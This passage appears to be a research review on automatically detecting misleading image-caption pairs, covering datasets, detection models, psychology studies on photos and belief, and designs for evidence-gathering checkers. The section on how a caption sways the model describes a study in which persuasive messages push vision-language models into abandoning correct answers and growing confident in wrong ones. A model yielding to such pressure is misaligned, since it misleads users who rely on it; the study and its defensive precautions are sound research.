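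The contradictory pairs mostly combine a false claim with the title of a fact-check that gives the image's real context. Frade and colleagues removed titles that simply deny the claim, such as "This image is not from France", because software can recognise a denial without working out what the image shows. They found that 56% of the out-of-context examples in COSMOS contained such wording, so scores on COSMOS may partly reflect how well a system recognises the language of fact-checks.

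Some of MultiCaption's labels rest on an inference that doesn't always hold. If caption X contradicts Y and agrees with Z, Frade and colleagues label Y and Z as contradictory. Suppose X is "A boat sinks off Greece in 2023", Y is "A boat sinks off Libya in 2016" and Z is "An overcrowded boat sinks". X contradicts Y, but both are compatible with Z. The researchers used this rule and a similar one for compatible captions to label 2,086 pairs, or 19% of the dataset. Most of the linked captions are probably specific enough for the rules to work, but the paper doesn't report an error rate for the rules.

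Training on these examples raised the F1 score of the language model Mistral 7B from 0.69 to 0.91 on captions in their original languages. Mistral also scored 0.91 on English translations, so a fact-checking team might not need to translate captions first. Gemma 7B, which had called every pair contradictory before training, went from 0.66 to 0.92.

These models all compared two texts that the researchers knew or assumed to be about the same picture, without using the picture itself. A new photo or generated image may have no second caption to compare. When there is one, a contradiction means at least one caption is wrong, but a fact-checker still needs a trustworthy record of the image's origin to tell which.

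### Marking the altered face and the altered words

A verdict on the whole pair gives a fact-checker little to work with. Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, set a more detailed task, known as DGM4, in which software must also mark the part of the image and the words that someone changed. Their dataset has about 230,000 news pairs, and they altered two-thirds of them in one or more of these ways:

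| Change | How the researchers made it | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Replaced the largest face with another person's | 66,722 |
| Face attribute | Reversed the expression, for example from a smile to anger | 56,411 |
| Text swap | Used a different caption that named the same person | 43,546 |
| Text attribute | Replaced sentiment words with opposite ones | 18,588 |

HAMMER, a model built for this task, first computes embeddings for small patches of the image and for each word of the caption. In training, it learns to bring the embeddings of original pairs together and push those of altered pairs apart. It then relates each patch to the caption and draws a box around the face it predicts was altered. In a deeper stage, it relates each word to the image and scores that word as original or altered. It uses a combined summary of the image and caption to predict whether the pair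 was altered and what type of change was made.

Shao and colleagues report that HAMMER was right on 86.4% of pairs, with an AUC of 93.2%. Its boxes overlapped the correct ones by 76% on average, and it identified altered words with 75% precision and 68% recall. A follow-up, *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond* (2023), introduces HAMMER++, which adds training on finer local detail.

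In a further experiment, HAMMER seemed to need both the image and the text mainly for finding altered words. On pairs with altered text, its F1 for marking words was 72%, compared with 38% for a version without the image. On pairs with altered faces, removing the text barely changed the average overlap of its boxes, which went from 75.7% to 75.6%. HAMMER therefore seems to find altered faces from traces in the picture, much as a forensic detector would.

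Changes to sentiment words were the hardest to detect. In one example, the altered caption includes the words "force" and "resign", while the people in the photo are smiling. This mismatch is a useful clue in this dataset, but newspapers often illustrate a resignation with an old photo of the minister smiling, so a checker that treats such mismatches as evidence against the caption will flag some honest reporting.

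Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* that both DGM4 and NewsCLIPpings create conflicts that someone trying to deceive would avoid. A forger who puts Donald Trump's face on Joe Biden's body, for example, will write Trump's name in the caption. They made a dataset of 260,970 pairs in which each altered image comes with matching text, so there may be no contradiction to find. Their model looks up photos and facts about the people named in the caption. Others have added outside evidence to HAMMER. *D-SECURE* (2026), for example, combines it with a checker that searches the web.

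### When the scene or the story changes

HAMMER was trained to detect altered faces and words, and it does badly when the problem is the whole scene. *DGM4+* (Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues, 2025) extends DGM4 with 5,000 generated news-style pictures of people in absurd places, such as a teacher addressing students on Mars. HAMMER's accuracy on these pictures was 19.1%. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, labelled only 32.8% of the scenes implausible.

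The same team then tried a simpler method in *SGS* (Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to caption the person and the background separately, and flagged the image if the two captions had little in common. This flagged 94.3% of the impossible scenes, but the test contained no ordinary photos, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Captions such as "a man in a suit" and "a brick wall" also have little in common, so the method could produce many false alarms on real news.

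*MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, October 2026) uses DGM4+ to study captions that change the story of an image. The model classifies each image-caption pair as authentic or manipulated. For manipulated pairs, it also decides whether the caption changes the story substantially or changes only descriptive details, and it marks the misleading words. It combines features from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, with purely visual features from DINOv2, and passes them to the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B. Training adjusted only 0.12% of the model's parameters and took about six minutes.

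MiD-VLM was right on 96.1% of the validation pairs, with an F1 of 0.97. Prasad and Chakravarthi chose the best version of the model using these same pairs, which tends to inflate scores a little. The model's explanations were less reliable, and it marked no words for 207 of the 446 manipulated pairs (46%). Prasad and Chakravarthi suggest that the model compresses the image and caption into one summary before marking words, which loses the detail needed to find the right ones.

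The more serious problem is that the "authentic" examples in this test appear to be AI-generated pictures of impossible scenes with accurate captions. Prasad and Chakravarthi describe the authentic pairs as genuine images with matching captions, but every picture that Singh and colleagues added in DGM4+ is AI-generated. They made 2,000 with literal captions, 1,500 with an added emotional detail and 1,500 with an unrelated story. MiD-VLM's training set has 1,400 authentic pairs and 1,050 of each manipulated type, exactly 70% of each group, which suggests that its authentic pairs are the ones with literal captions.

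The wording of the captions may also reveal which type they are. A language model wrote the literal captions in a neutral style without place names. For the other two types, the researchers added phrases such as "appears anxious" or built headlines from templates, often with a city's name. A model could learn these patterns without using the picture. MiD-VLM's high score therefore shows that it can separate three kinds of caption on generated images, but gives little reason to expect it to recognise an old flood photo under a new and plausible headline.

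### Matching words with parts of the image

A single similarity score can hide one unsupported word in an otherwise accurate caption. *UNMATCH* (Li, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) tries to preserve that detail by dividing the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and computing the cosine similarity between every word and every patch. It then records the highest score for each word across all patches and for each patch across all words.

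Suppose the caption is "Soldiers guard flooded hospital" and the photo shows soldiers in a flooded street with no hospital. The best scores might be 0.6 for "soldiers", 0.5 for "guard", 0.6 for "flooded" and 0.1 for "hospital". Their average is 0.45, the same as for a caption whose four words each scored 0.45. UNMATCH therefore also records the lower quartile (0.40 for the hospital caption, 0.45 for the other) and the share of words that score at least 0.5 (75% for the hospital caption, zero for the other). Together these numbers show that most of the hospital caption has strong support and a small part has very little.

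Matching in the other direction shows how much of the picture the caption accounts for. For example, a photo might contain a large crowd that the caption never mentions. UNMATCH repeats the process with two coarser grids, giving a total of 27 numbers. A small classifier combines these numbers with embeddings of the whole image and the whole caption.

The researchers tested UNMATCH on 838 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 641 of them false. It reached a balanced accuracy of 71.1% and a macro-F1 of 69.8%. A model given only the claim got a macro-F1 of 57.9%, so the image clearly helped. The patch-by-patch matching added less. A version without it, using only the whole-image and whole-caption embeddings, got 67.9%, and the 1.9-point difference is only slightly larger than the typical variation between training runs.

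Another test shows that UNMATCH does respond to the pairing. When the researchers swapped images among the true claims, the average probability it gave to "false" rose from 39% to 61%. But those images came from unrelated stories. Someone who deliberately reuses a photo will choose a closer match, and no patch of a flood photo corresponds to the word "Friday". UNMATCH would also still have trouble with the accurate insurance caption, because "claims" and "tenth" have no clear counterpart in a picture of a calculator.

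### How a caption can sway the model that checks it

Unlike these scores, a VLM can answer questions about the picture in words, such as how many people are in it, what a shop sign says or whether a street is wet. But a checker normally gives the model the caption along with the image, and text can change a model's answer about what is in a picture.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* with a dataset called CONTEXT-VQA. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 920 that all eleven VLMs in the study answered correctly. For each question they chose a tempting wrong answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages arguing for it. One question was about the position of the highest bird in a photo. The bird was flying, but Gemini wrote that it was sitting.

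The messages used four styles of persuasion. One repeated the wrong answer insistently, another argued from supposed visual details, a third claimed expertise, and the last used emotive language. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five models still answered correctly after a single message, and the average for all eleven models.

| Model | Average | Argument | Repetition | Emotive language | Claimed expertise |
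|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6 | 90.7 | 62.3 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 79.6 | 26.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.7 | 45.4 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4 | 10.5 | 59.3 | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| All eleven models | 51.7 | 43.5 | 50.9 | 61.5 | 51.3 |

Average accuracy fell by just over 48 percentage points, although the images hadn't changed and every model had previously answered all of these questions correctly. A model's accuracy on the original task was a poor predictor of how often it would switch to a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered 86.9% of the original 2,000 questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o's 86.4%, but it switched far more often.

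Models could also become confident in the wrong answer. After four rounds of persuasion, InternVL3-8B's confidence was in the highest range for 28.7% of the wrong answers it had been pushed towards, whereas at the start it had been below 25% for nearly all of them. A checker's stated confidence is therefore a poor safeguard against a persuasive caption.

The 48-point drop can't be read as an error rate for checkers, because the false text in the experiment came from a user who told the model directly that its answer was wrong, and chat models tend to give way to users. A checker receives the caption as something to judge, which should make the model more sceptical. Zhang and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning and tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well resist better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can interpret an image well enough to answer correctly,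 then switch to a wrong answer because of accompanying text.

Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to examine the image closely and give an answer consistent with it, but this helped only a little. For the four OpenAI and Google models, average accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, and GPT-4o-mini still got 77% of the questions wrong.

A better precaution is to have the model describe the image before it reads the caption. The checker can send only the image and ask what is visible, including any signs, the weather and the number of people, then use a separate request to have the model compare that description with the caption. The description may leave out the detail that matters, so the checker will sometimes need to ask about it specifically. "What is written on the placards?" is safer than "Are these people protesting about the dam?", because the second question includes the caption's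 claim.

A developer can test how much the caption affects the model by asking the same visual question without a caption, with the real caption and with one that claims the opposite. If the answer changes to match the caption, the model isn't providing independent evidence about the image. Hiding the caption is harder when someone has written it across the picture, as in most of the false-context images that Dufour and colleagues collected. The checker then has to crop out or cover the words before asking for a description, and keep the original image for the comparison.

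## Weighing emotional images, framing and stereotypes

A photo of a crying child beside a flooded house can make a post more convincing and still be an accurate record of the flood. Measuring how a picture affects readers therefore requires different evidence from checking whether the picture and its caption are true. Experiments can measure the effect by showing people the same claim with and without a picture. To judge the truth, a fact-checker needs the picture's history and the facts of the event.

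### Photos that prove nothing

Psychologists have often studied pictures that relate to a claim but give no evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and asked them to judge a statement about each one within three seconds. Half the names came with a photo of the person at work, such as a politician at a podium. The statement was "This famous person is alive" for some students and "This famous person is dead" for others.

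The photos made both groups more likely to answer "true", although the two statements contradict each other. This happened with 92 students in New Zealand and again with 48 in Canada, and in both samples the effect was significant only for unfamiliar names. In a third experiment, with 54 students, short descriptions of the photos had a similar effect, so trust in photography can't be the whole explanation. In the last experiment, 70 students judged trivia, such as whether macadamia nuts and peaches belong to the same evolutionary family. A photo of the nuts doesn't show whether they do, but photos like it raised belief in hard statements, with no significant effect on easy ones. Across the four experiments, the added photos or descriptions explained 5% to 19% of the variation in answers that remained after accounting for other factors.

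The usual explanation is that a photo makes a claim easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for truth. If so, a photo that makes a claim harder to follow should make people believe it less. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) tested this with 1,200 people, who judged claims that one commodity would rise in price more than another. People were more likely to accept a claim when it appeared with a photo of the first commodity, and less likely when the photo showed the second.

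Adding a photo to a statement usually makes people only slightly more likely to believe it. King-Nyberg's thesis, *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (2025), reports six experiments whose plans the researchers registered in advance. Across the first three, with 1,000 participants in total, Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30). In the fourth, 202 students judged 66% of statements true with a photo and 63% without one. In the fifth, with 275 students, the effect was not significant, possibly because the sample was too small to detect such a slight difference. Some photos lowered belief in the statements they accompanied.

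Repetition mattered far more than photos. In the fourth experiment, students who had already seen the statements once judged 73% of them true, compared with 56% for students seeing them for the first time. *The interplay between verbal and visual information* also found an effect of repetition but no effect of photos, in two studies with 352 participants who judged trivia or political headlines.

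The effect of photos also seems to depend on contrast between claims. In one experiment in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, each participant saw only claims with related photos, only claims with unrelated photos or only claims without photos. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they believed the claims. In a social media feed where nearly every post has a picture, a picture may therefore give a claim less of an advantage than most laboratory results suggest.

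### Pictures in news posts

Experiments with news have also found modest effects from adding images. Smelter and Calvillo's *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines* (2020) reports four experiments with 659 participants, in which pictures made true and false headlines seem more accurate by similar amounts. *A picture paints a thousand lies?* (2020) tested false posts about school shootings and refugees on 1,404 Americans, who found text with an image slightly more credible than text alone.

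Whether video makes false content more credible can depend on the topic. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false content about the disappearance of flight MH370 and about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For MH370, participants found text, AI-generated visuals and video equally credible. For Ukraine, they found video more credible than text or still images. The researchers suggest that out-of-context video can be plausible false evidence, especially on polarising issues.

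Viewers can form a false belief from content even when they rate its credibility as low. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians different versions of a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Viewers gave low credibility ratings to an AI-made fake and to a cruder edit, but both versions left them with a false belief about her. The AI fake also worsened their opinion of her. The study used video with sound, so still images may have different effects.

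Photos in the trivia experiments gave no evidence for the claims, whereas the image in a misleading pair often appears to prove the claim. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) came closer to that situation in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, where they showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated images and 20 true headlines with real photos. Participants rated each image's realism and how strongly it supported the headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of support. It did not depend on how surprising the image was.

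These figures are correlational, and the headlines may explain part of the association. An image of an ordinary event tends to look realistic, and a headline about that event is also easier to believe. Researchers would have to pair the same headline with more and less realistic images to isolate the image's effect.

Guo and colleagues also found that looking closely at the images may help a little. People who rated the images first gave false headlines an average belief score of 4.14, compared with 4.41 in a separate group that did not. Belief in true headlines was almost the same in both groups.

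### Emotional images and sharing

Vlasceanu, Goebel and Coman tested whether disturbing images raise belief more than milder ones. In *The Emotion-Induced Belief Amplification Effect* (2020), participants rated 42 statements, half of them true, on a scale from 1 to 100. They then saw each statement again with a strongly emotional image, a milder image or a blank screen, and later rated them all again without images. Other people had judged the two image sets equally representative of the statements, so the emotional set shouldn't have offered better evidence.

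| Image shown with the statement | Rise in belief, first experiment (102 people) | Rise in belief, repeat experiment (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly emotional | 8.5 points | 7.6 points |
| Milder | 6.1 points | 5.2 points |
| None | 5.2 points | 4.0 points |

Belief rose in every condition, which fits the other evidence on repetition. A strongly emotional image added about 2.4 points compared with a milder one and about 3.4 points compared with none (*d* between 0.17 and 0.28). The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements. So if a shocking picture makes a post more convincing to a reader, that reaction is not evidence for or against the claim.

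Pictures may also make people more willing to share a claim. SARMAC's *JARMAC Editor's Choice* (2019) reports that Elise Fenn and colleagues tested this in a simulated social media feed. Photos that gave no evidence about a statement increased belief, liking and sharing, whether the statement was true or false.

The evidence on outrage comes from headlines, not images. According to PsyPost's *Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds*, outrage made people more willing to share a headline but did not significantly change how accurate they thought it was. If images work the same way, a picture that provokes outrage could spread widely without convincing more viewers.

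AI systems that choose or repost content may have a similar weakness. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues simulated reposting decisions with four VLMs, using 500 political news items. Adding the image raised reposting rates by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. Claude 3 Haiku was the least affected. All four models are now old, and their simulated choices are weak evidence of what people would do. But the result is a reason not to let a model promote posts just because it rates them as engaging.

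### How framing can mislead without a false statement

Framing means presenting an event in a way that favours one interpretation of it. The communication scholar Robert Entman described it as "making some aspects of reality more salient", a definition that Arora, Yadav and colleagues use in *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025). In a photograph, framing comes from the choice of subject, crop, camera angle and moment.

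Suppose 200 people attend a public meeting about the Harrow dam, and four of them shout at the minister. A photographer can photograph the whole room or just those four. An editor can crop out the quiet rows behind them. A low camera angle can make the four look more threatening, and a long lens can make them seem closer to the minister than they were. The photographer might also catch the minister mid-word, with an expression that looks like a sneer.

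The caption, "Residents of Harrow met the minister on Tuesday", is accurate. A forensic detector finds no alteration, and the people in the photo are residents of Harrow. Yet readers may conclude that the meeting was nearly a riot. To check this, a fact-checker needs a wider shot, the photographer's other frames, a video or reliable accounts from people who were there.

Every photo leaves something out, so an omission alone isn't a fault. An omission matters if the missing part would change the answer to one of the questions the fact-checker wrote down at the start. The quiet rows matter to the question "Was the meeting violent?" but not to "Did residents meet the minister?"

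### How accurate pairs can reinforce a stereotype

A series of image-caption pairs can mislead even when none of them is false. Suppose a newspaper covers 100 local crimes, and 20 of the suspects belong to an ethnic minority. It prints the suspect's photo with half of the stories about minority suspects and a tenth of the others. Readers see photos of 10 minority suspects and 8 others, so the minority accounts for 56% of the faces but only 20% of the suspects.

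Each of those 18 photos and captions is accurate. The pattern appears only when someone counts the whole series and compares it with the stories that had no photo, so a fact-checker who has seen only one post can't tell whether it belongs to such a pattern.

For *Prime Suspects* (2000), the political scientists Franklin Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar showed Los Angeles residents a television news broadcast that included a crime report. They had digitally changed the suspect's skin colour, so that the same face appeared Black in one version and white in another. Seeing the Black suspect increased white viewers' support for harsh punishment and worsened their attitudes towards Black people, but it didn't have these effects on Black viewers.

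Because the face was the same, the experiment is good evidence that a suspect's apparent race can affect viewers even if the report doesn't mention race. It measured the effect of a single broadcast, so it doesn't show how much the effects of such images add up over years, or whether a still photo on social media has as large an effect.

### Teaching software to recognise persuasion and framing

Early work on automation focused on naming persuasion techniques. A 2021 task at SemEval, a series of research competitions in language processing, used 950 memes and a list of 22 techniques. Two of these, appeals to strong emotions and *transfer*, applied only to images. In transfer, an image gives its subject the good or bad associations of something else, for example by placing a politician next to a swastika. A 2024 task tested systems on memes in English, Arabic, Bulgarian and Macedonian. The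 labels recorded which techniques a meme used but not whether its claim was true, so a system could score well without checking any facts.

Raza and colleagues built ViLBias, a much larger dataset of 40,945 news articles with images, for detecting bias in news. In *Detecting and Reasoning about Bias in Multimodal Content* (2026), they define bias as directional framing that skews what readers notice or how they interpret it. Their examples include loaded wording, selective emphasis, cropping and mismatches between text and image. They distinguish this bias from misinformation.

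Three VLMs each labelled every pair three times. The researchers took each model's majority answer, then the majority across the three models. Twelve people reviewed the results, and the researchers changed the prompts based on their feedback. The automated labels then agreed with expert judgments at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. This figure does not measure how closely two experts working separately would agree.

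The labels classify 56% of the pairs as biased. The most accurate system combined the language model BERT with CLIP and matched 84.2% of the labels. Raza and colleagues report that adding images to the text improved detection by 3% to 5%, so most of the useful information was in the text. The labels came from models that had seen the images, so part of the gain may come from learning how those models respond to pictures.

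VLDBench covers the same months as ViLBias and some of the same outlets. Its prompt allowed a single rhetorical technique to trigger the label "likely disinformation", and 57% of its articles received that label, almost the same share that ViLBias classified as biased. One would expect similar shares if both sets of labels mainly reflected tone and framing, though the similarity doesn't prove that the datasets flagged the same articles.

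Arora and colleagues studied how news articles frame their subjects, without judging whether the articles were biased. They collected about 500,000 articles from 28 American outlets and had AI models label the texts and images with frames such as crime, health, economics and public opinion. Each text or image could have several frames, and the average was 3.6 for texts and 1.3 for images. In coverage of war, texts more often emphasised foreign relations and crime, while images more often showed speeches and military equipment. This difference may arise only because some subjects, such as speeches, are easier to photograph than others, such as treaties.

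Two of the researchers labelled 600 images by hand to test the image model. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.393. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and researchers often want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. Their average score on the Jaccard index, a more lenient measure, was 0.614. This index is the number of labels that both people chose divided by the number that either chose. For example, if one person chooses "crime" and "security" and the other chooses only "security", the index is 0.5.

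For 84.2% of the images, the model assigned at least one label that either of the two researchers had chosen. This is an easy test to pass, because the model could still miss other frames or add wrong ones. During development, the model also tended to assign the economic frame when someone in professional clothes appeared, apparently because it associated such clothes with wealth. The researchers told it not to do this, but they could only correct stereotypes they had noticed.

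### Whether these cues reveal manipulation

Supporters of cue-based detection argue that ordinary fact-checking misses many of the ways images mislead. The shouting residents, the ambulances above the story about school lunches and the newspaper's choice of suspects support this argument, since none involves a false statement or an altered image. Software that detects a tight crop or an unexplained choice of image could draw attention to the claim the image implies.

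Critics reply that honest images often have the same features. A truthful photo of a bombed hospital will shock people, and a calm picture of the building's undamaged side might give a worse account of what happened. A photographer also has to choose a moment and leave something out of the frame. A checker that treated emotional force as evidence of deception would be most suspicious of accurate reporting on wars, famines and disasters.

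Judgments of framing also vary from person to person. Arora and colleagues' two annotators had low agreement on which subjects an image emphasised, and readers on opposite sides of a conflict would probably disagree even more about whether it was unfair. An AI model can be consistent, but if it links suits with wealth or a minority with crime, it will repeat that mistake.

The supporters are right that accurate words and genuine images can mislead together. Whether a strong emotional or visual cue is good evidence that a particular pair misleads depends on how often the same cue appears in honest pairs, which neither ViLBias nor the framing study measured. The experiments on belief didn't measure this either, because they tested how readers respond to pictures, not how often liars and honest reporters use them.

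### When a cue should affect the verdict

A cue such as a strongly emotional image can help a team decide which posts to check first, even if it is only weak evidence that a post is misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are misleading, and strongly emotional images appear in 60% of the misleading posts and 40% of the honest ones. The posts with these images would then include 60 misleading posts and 360 honest ones, so about 14% of them would be misleading. A team with time for 100 checks would find about 14 misleading posts by choosing from this group, compared with about 10 by choosing at random from all 1,000. But if the team labeled every post in the group misleading, it would be wrong about six times out of seven.

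These rates are invented, and they would change with the subject. In a collection of war photos, 90% of both honest and misleading posts might contain a shocking image, so the cue would not help tell them apart.

The possible harm is another reason to check a post early. Guo and colleagues propose that platforms give priority to realistic images that seem to provide strong evidence for their text. This makes sense because readers are likely to believe such a post even if it is false. But most honest news photos are also realistic and relevant, so giving a post priority shouldn't lower anyone's opinion of it before the check is complete.

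Cues can also help a fact-checker describe how a post persuades. Others can check a description such as "the photo is a close crop of four people shouting" against the full frame, but they have much less to test in "the photo is manipulative". The first kind of description can appear in a report on an accurate post, as long as the report doesn't present it as a fault.

A cue should count toward a verdict only when the fact-checker can name a belief it creates and show, with evidence from outside the image and caption, that the belief is false. The fact-checker can test whether the image creates the belief by imagining another honest picture in its place, as with the minister's ribbon-cutting photo.

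When a fact-checker suspects a stereotype, the evidence has to match the scope of the finding. A count of a newspaper's stories can support a finding about its coverage, but not a finding that one accurate photo and caption are false. But if a post uses a photo of one suspect to claim that a whole minority is violent, the fact-checker can judge that post alone, because one person's photo can't support a claim about the group.

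Suppose a full video in the Harrow case shows four people shouting for ten seconds during an otherwise calm two-hour meeting. The fact-checker can report that the photo is genuine and the caption accurate, but that together they give a false impression of a violent meeting. If the video instead shows people throwing chairs for most of the evening, the same close crop gives a fair impression.

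## Building a checker that gathers evidence

An automated checker can do much of this work by running searches, reading the results and comparing them with the post. As in the COVE experiments, most of the difficulty is in finding an image's true context and recognising when that context is missing.

### The steps from claim to verdict

Designs differ in detail, but an evidence-based checker usually works through six steps:

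1. Extract the claim. The checker reads the text, including any words on the image, and splits it into statements that evidence could support or contradict. At least one statement covers what the post uses the image to show.
2. Search by image. The checker runs a reverse image search and saves the captions, titles and dates of the matching pages.
3. Search by text. The checker turns the statements into queries and looks for reports and photos of the event.
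4. Filter the results. It removes duplicates and irrelevant pages, and records the date and reliability of each source.
5. Compare the evidence with each statement separately.
6. Give a verdict with an explanation that cites the pages, or abstain.

*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offers other researchers a baseline checker, AgentFact, which filters its search results. A language model sorts the images into near-duplicates, other pictures of the same event and unrelated pictures, and AgentFact discards the unrelated ones. It also labels each text source as reliable, unreliable, satire or unsure.

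For the comparison, *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) defines three useful statuses. A statement is *supported* if applicable evidence agrees with what the image shows, *contradicted* if applicable evidence conflicts with something clearly visible, and *unverified* if the evidence is incomplete. A source is applicable only if it concerns the same thing, property and context as the statement. A failed search leaves a statement unverified and doesn't count against the image.

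The invented post from the similarity example pairs the caption "Floodwater fills the streets of Harrow this morning" with an eleven-year-old photo of a flood in another town, here called Eastbrook. CLIP-style similarity would rate this pair an excellent match. A checker that searches might record the following.

| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Streets in Harrow flooded this morning | Two local news reports and an official flood warning, all from today | Supported |
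| The photo shows Harrow | A newspaper page with the same photo and a caption naming Eastbrook | Contradicted |
| Someone took the photo this morning | An archived copy of that page from eleven years ago | Contradicted |

The search also returns a blog that copied the post an hour after it appeared. The checker drops this page because it adds no independent evidence. It then reports that the flood is real but the photo shows Eastbrook eleven years ago, and it links to the archived page.

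If the image search had found nothing, the last two statements would be unverified. The checker should then confirm the flood and abstain on the photo. A checker forced to choose between "true" and "false" would probably answer "true", because everything it found supports the text.

### What search added to the early designs

Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, built an early checker, the consistency-checking network, which used the image to find up to 20 web pages and the caption to find up to ten other images. From the web pages, it took captions, titles and the names of people, places and things linked to the picture. It then compared the caption with the retrieved text, the image with the retrieved images, and the image with the caption.

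Much of what a search returns is irrelevant, so the network learns how much weight to give each result. If *q* is the embedding of the caption and *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the embeddings of the text results, the weight of result *j* is

*p*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *m*ⱼ) / (exp(*q* · *m*₁) + … + exp(*q* · *m*ₙ))

where *q* · *m*ⱼ is higher for results that match the caption more closely. Three results with matching scores of 3, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network does the same for images.

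The first version was 73.5% accurate on NewsCLIPpings, and both kinds of search helped. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the images from the caption search, to 57.4% without the captions and titles from the image search, and to 71.8% without the names. Adding batch normalisation, a routine adjustment that puts the outputs of the network's parts on a similar scale, raised accuracy to 84.2%, a gain about as large as the one from the images. The final version reached 84.7%, compared with 66.1% for a version of CLIP trained on the same task without evidence.

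The evidence also helped people. Eight online workers who saw the search results for 100 pairs averaged 81.0% accuracy and recognised 79.5% of the false pairs. Workers in the original NewsCLIPpings study, who had no evidence, recognised 35% of the false pairs. In a second study with 100 other pairs, accuracy was 86.2% when workers saw the results the network weighted most heavily and 77.7% when they saw the results it weighted least. The weights can therefore help a person decide which results to read first.

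*SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the specialised network with a VLM that also explains its verdict. An internal check looks for conflicts between the image and the caption, using Google software that identifies people and objects in the picture. An external check compares the caption with text from pages that contain the image. A language model then produces the final verdict from both results.

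Qi and colleagues trained the model on news photos first and then on mismatched pairs. The table shows how different versions did on NewsCLIPpings.

| Version | False pairs caught | True pairs passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLM | 4.6% | 90.3% | 47.4% |
| Original VLM with web evidence | 92.9% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| Trained VLM, internal check only | 84.9% | 94.0% | 88.2% |
| Full SNIFFER | 86.9% | 91.8% | 88.4% |

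Web evidence greatly improved the untrained model but added only 0.2 points to the trained one, and even that gain is doubtful. Half the pairs are false, so overall accuracy should equal the average of the two middle columns, but in the last two rows it is about one point lower. Those averages are 89.45% without web evidence and 89.35% with it.

One reason for the small effect is that fewer than 60% of the pairs had any web evidence. A more serious problem, shown in the second row, is that the untrained model rejected 24% of the true pairs when given web evidence, largely because the search had returned irrelevant pages or missed the relevant ones. The model often treated a lack of support as a contradiction, which a separate "unverified" status would help prevent.

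Ten people judged 20 false pairs, and when they had first taken a pair for real, SNIFFER's explanation changed their minds 87% of the time. Every pair was false, so the test doesn't show whether people would reject an equally fluent explanation that was wrong.

### Training one model for several kinds of fault

SNIFFER was built only for out-of-context images. In *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to detect false text, altered images and mismatched pairs. The model receives images found by searching for the text, text from pages that contain the image being checked, and background material such as Wikipedia articles. Software first converts the retrieved images into captions, so the model can't compare two photos directly. Yan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters when visual details are needed to tell one flood from another.

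TRUST-VL's training data consist of 198,253 examples with step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's conclusion didn't match the known label, the researchers gave it hints based on the right answer until it matched. GPT-4o therefore wrote some of this reasoning to fit a conclusion, so a convincing explanation from TRUST-VL is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

The researchers removed three parts in turn: the written reasoning, the shared steps in which the model analyses the text and describes the image before looking for a particular fault, and a module that extracts different visual details depending on the question. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks.

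| Version | MMFakeBench | Factify2 (false text) | DGM4 (altered faces) | NewsCLIPpings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.3% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| Without written reasoning | 83.6% | 87.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Without shared steps | 84.6% | 99.2% | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| Without visual module | 84.6% | 89.2% | 72.8% | 87.3% |

The visual module and the shared steps mattered most for altered faces, where the clues are small. None of these tests removed the retrieved evidence, so they don't show how much search contributed.

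Across seven benchmarks, TRUST-VL averaged 86.2%, compared with 77.7% for OpenAI's o1, the best of the other models. Much of that lead comes from altered faces, on which o1 did no better than guessing. TRUST-VL had also been trained on examples from the four datasets in the table. On the three benchmarks that were new to it, TRUST-VL averaged 79.7% and o1 averaged 75.5%.

### Requiring evidence for real claims

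AVerImaTeC has 1,297 image-text claims from published fact-checks, whereas researchers made the pairs in NewsCLIPpings and DGM4. Annotators rewrote each AVerImaTeC claim so that it makes sense without the original article, then recorded the questions a fact-checker would need to answer and the web pages that answer them.

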